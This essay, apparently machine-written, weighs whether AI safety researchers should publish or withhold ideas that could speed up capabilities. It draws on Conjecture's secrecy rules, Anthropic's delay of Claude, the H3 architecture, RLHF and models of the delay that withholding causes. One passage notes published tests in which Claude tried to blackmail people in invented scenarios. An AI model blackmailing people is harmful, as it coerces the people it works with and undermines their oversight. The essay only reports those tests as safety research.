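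Conjecture's staff had to label every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while staff could share a private one with whole groups, such as another safety lab. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to everything. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Private information could become public only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was considering Paul Christiano and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, as the trusted outsiders. It would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including executives.

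The company kept secrets from its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people know them. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or 21 percent. With only five people, it would be 77 percent.

Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reviewed the first eight months of their company, Conjecture. Many people had praised its secrecy policy, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, and the team knew of only one that had done so privately. Other companies kept releasing more capable models. The team also concluded that most of their own work had made no meaningful progress on AI safety, though they did not blame secrecy for this. They decided to publish all their non-hazardous work faster and with less polish.

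Conjecture still published influential research under these rules. Its staff wrote the December 2022 report on sparse autoencoders that two other groups could build on the following year. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* lists this report among the company's main work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and notes that the rules may have kept other research private.

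It is unclear whether anyone still applies the rules. *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All*, by the blogger gcoleman86, reports that Leahy left in March 2026 to become American director of ControlAI, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI. If so, the policy's line of succession would have made his co-founder Gabriel Alfour the coordinator.

### Anthropic and the first Claude

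In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement of its strategy published in March 2023, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It was also cautious about showing the public what its best models could do. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it until March 2023, when public models had nearly caught up.

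Anthropic has said that it weighs the safety benefit of each piece of research against the risk of speeding up AI, and that it has a formal review for difficult cases. The details of that review do not appear to be public.

Anthropic withheld a demonstration more than an idea when it held back Claude. It had already published a long paper in April 2022 on how to train a helpful assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the public waited roughly six to eight months for a chatbot like the one Anthropic already had.

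That wait might have been longer if OpenAI had known nothing about Claude. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If they are right, a rumour about Claude helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid by holding the model back.

Anthropic does not seem to have withdrawn its statement about publishing capability research, but it no longer waits for its rivals to catch up before it releases a model. Its Claude Fable 5 was the best closed model in the June 2026 comparison of open and closed models. Anthropic would now have a commercial reason to keep its training methods private even without a safety reason, and outsiders can't tell which matters more.

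### Why success is hard to see

MIRI has never published its failed project in full, so outsiders can't check whether any part of it would have helped capabilities research, or whether another group has since found the same thing. Conjecture told staff to discuss secret projects aloud rather than in writing whenever they could. Ideally, people who didn't need to know wouldn't even learn how many there were. These precautions are sensible, but they also leave no record that would show how long a withheld idea takes to be rediscovered.

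The public record therefore mostly covers published safety research, and even that record is uneven. When engineers use a safety paper to build a better model, people notice and argue about it. Hundreds of other papers may have had no such effect, but nobody has counted them. We should bear this in mind when considering the clearest known case of others using safety research for capabilities, Anthropic's work on induction heads.

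### Induction heads and H3

An induction head is a small mechanism that language models develop during training. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in the text and "Mrs" appears again, the induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and predicts the word that followed it, "Dalloway". Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in December 2021. In March 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues there presented evidence that the heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

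That December, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, released H3, a design based on state space models, which read a text while updating a fixed-size memory. These models need less computation than Transformers to handle long texts, but they were worse at language. To find out why, the group gave them simple artificial tests, including one based on induction heads. In that test, a model read a string of random symbols and had to recall which one had followed a special marker. A Transformer's attention mechanism got every answer right, while an earlier state space model got about 36 percent.

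The group then designed a layer to fix the weakness. As in attention, each token produces a query Q, a key K and a value V, and the layer calculates

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The "shift" part remembers the previous token's key, so multiplying it by the current value records that one token followed another. The "diag" part stores that record for the rest of the text. When the first token appears again, its query retrieves the one that followed. This is very close to what an induction head does, and H3 got all the answers right.

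H3 clearly drew on Anthropic's work, but only to a limited extent. The group also used a test called associative recall, in which a model has to remember several pairs of symbols. Researchers had tried neural networks on a version of this test since at least 2014. The earlier state space model scored 86 percent on it, so the induction-head test made the weakness much more obvious. Without Anthropic's work, the group would probably still have seen the problem, though it might have taken longer. The rest of H3 drew on linear attention and earlier state space models, and H3's speed came from a new way to run the calculations on graphics chips.

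H3 did not replace the Transformer. At 125 million parameters, it predicted text slightly worse than a Transformer, although a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the Transformer. H3 mattered mainly as a step towards Mamba, which Dao and Albert Gu released in December 2023. Mamba's basic building block combines a simplified version of H3's with another standard layer, and its main new idea is that what the model retains depends on its input. Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention. It is not publicly known whether the leading closed models do anything similar.

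Anthropic's safety research provided a useful test that contributed to designs companies now use. The test was two steps removed from Mamba, which still needed an important idea of its own.

### Should interpretability researchers publish?

The case shows how hard it is to sort research into safety and capabilities. Anthropic's policy was generally not to publish capability work, but it published its research on induction heads because they helped to explain how models behave. A reviewer in early 2022 would have had trouble foreseeing H3. Soares raised this worry in 2018 and applied it to interpretability in April 2023. He still wanted people to do interpretability research, but thought they should keep it private if it gave them understanding that could significantly advance capabilities.

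Most arguments for publishing are about how research improves. After talking to many interpretability researchers, Leahy and colleagues concluded that much useful knowledge was in short experiments that nobody had written up. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly agreed in a comment on their review. He added that academics often avoid discussing partial results in public for fear of being scooped, which researchers at independent organisations have less reason to worry about. Another commenter, Ben Pace, had urged Conjecture to publish its ideas so that others could judge them. MIRI might also have learned sooner from outside criticism that its main project was failing, though we can't know that.

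Some safety researchers argue for keeping an idea private because someone else will find it anyway, which is usually given as a reason to publish. If others are bound to discover the idea on the way to more powerful AI, a safety researcher can wait for them to publish it and then discuss it freely, losing little by the delay. This works only if safety research doesn't need the idea in the meantime and if the group that finds it publishes it, which a company might not do.

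H3 supports a fairly relaxed policy on publishing research that describes how existing models work, since even the best-known use of such research for capabilities was indirect. The case for keeping a finding private is much stronger when it immediately suggests a cheaper way to train a model, because every developer could use it at once.

### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF had a far larger effect than H3. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, using it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. OpenAI then applied it to language models and used it to train ChatGPT in 2022.

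Christiano's wild guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by only a few days. He argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, and that others had a growing incentive to develop RLHF as models improved. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have left people underestimating what their models could do, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed, cancelling most of the benefit of the delay. He wanted RLHF to exist because he saw it as a basic step towards training AI on tasks that people find hard to judge.

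His critics pointed to the success of ChatGPT. Within about ten weeks of its release, Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and Google a rival chatbot, Bard. If RLHF made ChatGPT popular, its main effect was to attract money and competitors to the whole field. An estimate based only on how much RLHF improved the models would leave out this effect.

We can partly check Christiano's reply that imitation learning worked nearly as well. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. They also preferred RLHF to imitation alone when the models were the same size, so RLHF did improve on imitation. But in May 2023 a team led by Meta trained a model called LIMA to imitate just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In 65 percent of comparisons, judges rated its answers at least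 as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

LIMA started from a newer base model, and its makers had already seen ChatGPT, so they knew what a good assistant looked like. The result makes it plausible that someone could have built a popular chatbot without RLHF, but it doesn't show that anyone would have done so by 2023.

OpenAI could have built ChatGPT even if the 2017 paper had stayed private, because it had developed the method itself. Keeping the paper private would mainly have slowed other companies, so publication matters less to this dispute than it first seems. To delay ChatGPT, Christiano's team would have had to not do the research, or persuade OpenAI not to use it.

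### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

Christiano also argues that safety researchers should share more about what existing models can do. He set out his reasons in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which he wrote at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), a group he had helped to start that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He wanted the group to publish its tests, its results and its observations about agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. He thought it should also publish small improvements in how to build agents when these were hard to separate from the results.

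Christiano favored sharing mainly because people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company that thinks its model is harmless won't spend much on protecting it from thieves, and governments tend to act only when they can see what AI can do. The people pushing hardest for progress already know their models well and would learn the least from a public report. Christiano's wild guess was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

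He also thought the loss was smaller than it looks, because speeding up work on agents now uses up easy improvements that others would have made later. He guessed that if better agents bring AI progress forward by one day, slower progress later gives back about half a day, though he said he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of preparation when AI is very powerful is worth at least twice as much as a day now. If it is worth exactly twice as much, the half-day gained later is worth one day now, which cancels the loss. If no time is gained later, the loss is a full day.

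Christiano bases part of his argument on parallel invention. He says that chain-of-thought prompting appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. He therefore doubted that keeping quiet about such tricks would achieve much. By his account, few people took up the idea at first because access to GPT-3 was limited and the trick did not yet work very well. This example is good evidence about simple ideas that anyone with access to a model can try, but it provides little evidence about ideas that take months of work or a large training run to test.

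ARC Evals was more cautious than Christiano. The next day, it published a description of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts, the design of the agents and any detailed account of their strengths and weaknesses.

### When safety research stays inside a company

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that much of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should do more to publish it.

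If a company finds a way to stop models from deceiving their users and keeps it private, its rivals may release models without that protection. Other safety researchers may also spend months repeating the work. Even quick rediscovery wastes effort, because the second team could have been working on something else. Safety researchers who want to slow capabilities hope that others will take a long time to rediscover withheld ideas, but a long delay in rediscovering a safety technique leaves other developers' models less safe.

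Companies sometimes have a good reason to withhold safety research. Work on scalable oversight, meaning research on ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check, can also make a model more useful. Details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards could help criminals. Other research goes unpublished because nobody has time to write it up.

Withholding results for fear of bad publicity is harder to defend. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude tried to blackmail people in invented scenarios, and many news stories treated this as a scandal about Claude. Some safety researchers complained that the press had punished the company for being open. Another company might decide to keep such results to itself, even though publishing them would not show anyone how to build a more powerful model.

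A company can also share a result with other developers without making it public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement for its members to exchange some safety information. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies have to share. Academics and independent safety groups may still not see the results.

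## How much delay does holding back an idea cause?

Nobody has measured how long withholding an AI idea delays progress, but we can estimate it. The estimate depends on the chance that the idea works, the chance that a capable developer would notice and use it, the time until someone rediscovers it or finds a substitute, and the amount of progress that depends on it in the meantime. Most of these numbers have to be guesses, but working through them shows which guesses affect the estimate most.

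### The most that a more efficient method can be worth

Many capability ideas let a developer get the same result with less computing power. A convenient measure for these is effective compute, which is the computing power a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of G each year and an idea multiplies efficiency by m. Developers without the idea then fall behind by the time that ordinary growth takes to supply a factor of m:

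D = ln m / ln G years.

If we assume m = 1.2 and G = 3, D is 0.17 years, so no capability would arrive more than about two months late, even if the idea stayed secret for a century.

The delay can also be zero. If another group publishes the idea in three years, a capability due in one year arrives two months late, but a capability due in four years arrives on time. By then every developer has the idea, and effective compute is as high as it would have been if the idea had never been held back.

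A growth factor of 3 is probably too low, which makes the delay look too long. By one disputed estimate, better methods alone raised efficiency 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Multiplying the two yearly rates gives a G of about 11, which reduces the estimated delay to only four weeks.

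But G could fall if chips ran short or governments restricted their use. At G = 1.5, the same idea gives the same gain as more than five months of growth. If growth stopped, developers could not make up for the missing idea, and the delay would last until someone found it. Keeping methods secret would therefore matter more under an international halt to frontier AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) favours such a halt and lists the protection of algorithmic secrets among the open research questions.

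### An ordinary idea

Consider a researcher who has an untested idea with m = 1.2. Assume that it has a 30 percent chance of working and that, if it does and she publishes it, there is a 50 percent chance that a capable developer uses it. If others find it at a rate of r per year, the average delay to a capability due in t years, given that the idea works and developers would use it, is

e^(−rt) · (1 − e^(−rD)) / r.

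The first factor is the chance that nobody else has found the idea by time t. The rest is slightly less than D, because someone may find the idea during the extra wait. With G = 3, the formula gives these delays:

| Mean wait for another finder | Capability due in 1 year | Capability due in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 days | 3 minutes |
| 1 year | 21 days | 9 hours |
| 20 years | 57 days | 47 days |

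We still have to multiply by 0.15, the chance that the idea works and a developer uses it. With a mean wait of one year, this gives an expected delay of about three days for the nearer capability and less than an hour and a half for the more distant one.

The mean wait for rediscovery matters much less for near capabilities than for distant ones. A researcher worried about systems that might arrive next year gains at most a few extra days of delay if her idea turns out to be hard to find.

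A substitute that works equally well ends the delay just as rediscovery does, so the rate at which such substitutes arrive adds to r. A slightly worse substitute removes most of the delay. For example, if developers can get a factor of 1.15 some other way, the secret idea would add only a further factor of 1.04, so withholding it delays them by two weeks.

It is often unclear how good a substitute is. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some users. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* cited the chatbot as evidence that imitation learning could not replace RLHF in a commercial product. This argument relied on someone else's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF.

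### When later ideas build on the first

So far we have assumed that the idea gives a single boost and leads to nothing else. If other researchers would have built on it, withholding it also postpones their work, and some of that delay can remain after the idea becomes known.

Let s be the share of later growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) that comes from follow-up ideas, and let W be the wait until someone else finds the first idea. During the wait, the field loses that share of its growth. Once the idea is out, growth returns to its full rate, but the follow-up work is still W years behind schedule. Every later capability arrives late by

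s × W.

If follow-up ideas supply 5 percent of progress and the wait is two years, the lasting delay is about five weeks. In the extreme case where all progress depends on the idea, the delay is the full two years.

This delay lasts only as long as the line of research keeps yielding improvements. If the idea leads to ten improvements and no more, the field eventually has all ten whether or not the idea was held back. Researchers who start late may also find them faster, with better hardware and more colleagues.

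Programming contests offer some evidence that access to other people's work speeds up progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) models a field in which people either start afresh or improve one component of the best solution they know. Small improvements come in bursts after each new record, but only people who can see the record-setting solution can make them.

One study tested the effect of withholding ideas using 19 contests on hard optimisation problems. In the earlier contests, everyone could see every solution from the start. The later ones hid all solutions for the first two days. Over equal lengths of time, contestants set about 2.3 times as many new records when solutions were visible as when they were hidden. Taken at face value, this means that hiding every solution for two days delayed progress by just over a day.

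That is a large effect, but it comes from hiding everything, and a researcher who withholds one idea hides very little of what her field knows. The count also gives all records equal weight, however small the improvement. When solutions are public, anyone can copy the leading one, change one detail and set a new record by a tiny margin.

Yin and Wang also found that in contests with hidden solutions, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steadily. Record holders may be better programmers, but they can also build on the best solution, which their competitors can't see. An AI company with a secret method has the same advantage. If a safety researcher shelves her idea, nobody builds on it, so her silence could delay progress at the frontier more than a leading company's secrecy does.

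Later progress may also make up some of the delay. Christiano guesses that if work on AI agents speeds up by a day, half of that day is lost later through slower progress. If the same were true here, these delays would be cut in half. In a footnote to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he adds that the amount lost must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. He thinks it is positive for software and well below zero for chips. He has also seen people argue that early progress builds momentum and speeds up later progress further, but he finds this less convincing.

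### A rare idea

An idea from an odd line of work that few others follow is less likely to succeed, and developers are less likely to notice it, but it could open a new field.

| Input | Ordinary idea | Rare idea | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 30% | 10% | Assumed |
| Chance that a developer would use it | 50% | 30% | Assumed |
| Efficiency gain m | 1.2 | 3 | 1.2 assumed; 3 from Cottier's estimate for the Chinchilla scaling laws |
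| Growth G per year | 3 | 3 | Assumed |
| Mean wait | 1 year | 10 years | Assumed |
| Share of progress that builds on it | 0 | 10% | Assumed |
| **Expected delay, capability due in 1 year** | 3 days | 11 days | Calculated |
| **Expected delay, capability due in 5 years** | Under 2 hours | 11 days | Calculated |

If the rare idea works and developers would use it, withholding it delays capabilities by about a year on average. For near capabilities, the delay comes mostly from losing the idea's threefold gain, which equals one year's growth at G = 3. For distant ones, it comes from postponing follow-up work, which delays them by 10 percent of a ten-year wait, or one year. Multiplying the average delay by the 3 percent chance that the idea works and gets used gives an expected delay of 11 days.

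Holding back an untested idea causes an expected delay of 11 days. In most cases it causes no delay, but in a few it causes a delay of a year or more. If the researcher tests the idea and finds that it works, the expected delay from holding it back rises to nearly four months. The test result may therefore need more protection than the untested idea did.

There are few published guesses to compare. Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own work at OpenAI is of the same order. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that OpenAI would have slowed progress towards human-level AI by one to four weeks if it had not released ChatGPT. Another estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at building such AI. Both were discussing a product launch, which attracts investment as well as revealing an idea. If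 the most famous launch in the field sped up progress by a few weeks or months, it would be exceptional for withholding one method to delay progress by several months.

### Would someone else have done it?

The usual argument for publishing an idea is that someone else would have come up with it anyway. Christiano makes a version of this argument about simple tools built on language models. He says several people independently developed programs like LangChain and AutoGPT, which string together many calls to a model, and that the programs became popular before they really worked.

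He also distrusts large estimates in general. Progress depends on chips, funding, trained staff and customer demand, among other things, and he complains that people's claims about what speeds it up often add up to far more than 100 percent. But a commenter in the RLHF discussion pointed out that the variances, which are the squares of the typical effects, add up to 100 percent, not the effects themselves. If yearly AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, as many as 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

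Critics of the "someone else" argument reply that it assumes too much certainty about what others would do, and uncertainty about the rediscovery rate does make a big difference. If we were sure that the mean wait was one year, the chance that nobody else would find the idea in three years would be 5 percent. If we were only 80 percent sure, and the mean wait would otherwise be 20 years, the chance would be 21 percent, mostly because of the less likely 20-year wait.

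Other groups also respond to what the first group does, as the rush to compete with ChatGPT showed, so we can't assume that they would have kept to the same schedule without it. Still, releasing a product three months early need not bring every later system forward by three months. Without the early release, scaling and research would have continued during those months, and regulators would probably have taken notice later too.

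### Ideas that developers have but do not pursue

On another view, AI companies have plenty of ideas but lack the will to pursue them. Nearly any idea a safety researcher could suggest has probably already occurred to somebody at each company. But that person may not decide what the company works on, and even the people who decide can test only a few ideas, especially if the tests need a large training run.

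Suppose a company has a list of 200 plausible ideas and enough chips to test 20 a year. If it picks at random and keeps refilling the list, an idea waits about ten years to be tested. These numbers are assumed, but the history of OpenAI's o1 suggests that known ideas do wait. Some of o1's main ingredients had been public since 2022, and no rival released a similar model before OpenAI did.

If this view is right, withholding an idea that companies already have causes no delay, but drawing attention to it could still speed up progress. When a method is widely discussed, the people who set research priorities have it in mind. They also risk less embarrassment by backing it, because a failure will look like a reasonable mistake. A persuasive essay about a neglected old technique could therefore speed up AI more than a new idea would.

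Most ideas get very little attention. Researchers ignore suggestions that come without strong experimental results or a well-known name, because there are too many to try. But the average researcher may matter less than a few pioneers. Someone stuck on an unusual approach will search for the piece she is missing, and might find it in a paper that almost nobody else has read.

Some people who think attention matters also suspect that certain ideas would stay undiscovered for a very long time if their discoverers kept quiet. Long waits do occur, as with Simon's model of word frequencies. But a researcher's feeling that nobody else would think of something is weak evidence, because she can't see the lists of ideas inside companies.

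### What secrecy costs safety research

Secrecy also slows down safety research. If ten times as many equally skilled people work on capabilities as on safety, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capability research by about 10 percent. Their accidental contribution to capabilities is presumably much smaller. If they all stopped publishing and this halved their progress on safety, it would prevent only a few percent of capability progress.

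This is a strong argument against blanket secrecy, though it applies less to a single idea. It also fails if safety researchers sometimes produce results far more useful to AI companies than the companies' own research, as critics of RLHF believe they did.

Comparing how much a result speeds up each field may not be enough, either. Part of the safety problem may take many years of work that has to be done in sequence, which extra staff can't shorten. In that case, a result that speeds up both fields could leave too little time to finish that work, even if it helps safety more.

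Secrecy also deprives the researcher of criticism. People outside the leading companies can't see what has already failed there, so they tend to overestimate how new and good their ideas are. If a researcher is too worried to test an idea or show it to anyone, she may keep it secret for years without learning that it doesn't work.

Some have proposed that a safety-minded team could accumulate private insights and use them itself. *Strategies for differential divulgation of key ideas in AI* warns that the team loses its advantage once others reinvent an insight openly or publish something better. It recommends collecting fundamental understanding over techniques, because techniques change often while an understanding of how learning algorithms work may stay relevant for decades. But other safety researchers would also most like to build on fundamental understanding, so hiding it would probably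 hinder their work the most.

### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding an idea achieves nothing if someone else with the same idea publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that someone is likely to publish even when everyone involved wants what is best for the world.

In their model, N people can each release something whose true value to the world is V. Each estimates V with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

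1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the true value of releasing an idea, V, is −1, so release is harmful, and people's estimates of V have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If each person releases the idea when their estimate is positive, one person acting alone releases it 16 percent of the time. Because the most optimistic person determines whether the idea gets out, the chance of release rises to about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten.

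The delay estimate also depends on how likely the other people who have the idea are to keep quiet. If ten people have it, one person's silence matters only if the other nine also keep quiet, which happens 21 percent of the time in this example.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. His silence probably delayed nothing, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had made the same discovery and published it that spring, although Leo Szilard had asked Joliot-Curie not to. In the late 1970s, when apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

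The same problem can cause too much secrecy. If every author of a joint paper can veto publication, the most pessimistic author decides, and useful work may go unpublished.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can compare their reasons, take a vote or, if they can't safely talk, imagine how a vote would go. They can also require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two people and 1 for four. In 1974, biologists agreed as a group to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the risks at a conference the following February.

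The higher threshold works without any communication, but each person needs a rough idea of how many others could act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that rational people can allow for the curse, so it is not a flaw in independent action as such. Bostrom and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that most people could do the calculation.

They also concede that history may not support their advice. Much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. But people may just remember the successes better than the failures, and we can't infer much from a leaked document about a leaked training method, which nobody can take back.

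Christiano accepted that small groups should not act alone against the consensus on risk. He thought most AI safety researchers supported sharing information about what models can do, and said he would become more sceptical of sharing it if he learned that most opposed it.

### Options between secrecy and publication

In the one-boost model, a researcher who waits six months to publish delays only the capabilities due within those six months, by at most two months when m = 1.2 and G = 3. In the rare case where a tenth of later progress depends on the idea, the same wait causes a lasting delay of about 18 days. Waiting therefore does little to delay capabilities directly, but it gives her time to test the idea and get advice.

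She can also share the idea with a few trusted people, who can check it and use it in safety research. But any of them might leak it. If she tells ten people and each has a 2 percent chance per year of letting it reach AI developers (an assumed figure), the effective rediscovery rate rises by 0.2 per year. This shortens a mean wait of one year to ten months, which hardly matters, but it shortens a mean wait of 20 years to four. She should therefore tell fewer people about an idea that others would take longer to rediscover.

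Publishing only the part of an idea that helps safety is attractive when that part is easy to separate from the rest. For example, a researcher might report that a model can deceive its users but leave out the training technique that made it capable enough to do so. Often the parts are hard to separate, as with the small improvements to agents that Christiano wanted evaluators to publish.

Publishing part of an idea also helps others find the rest sooner. If the researcher publishes none of the three-part idea described earlier, other people take an average of 22 months to find all of it. If she publishes one part, they take an average of 18 months to find the rest, and if she publishes two, they take 12. She may not notice the problem until she finds the last part herself, when the other parts have been public for years.
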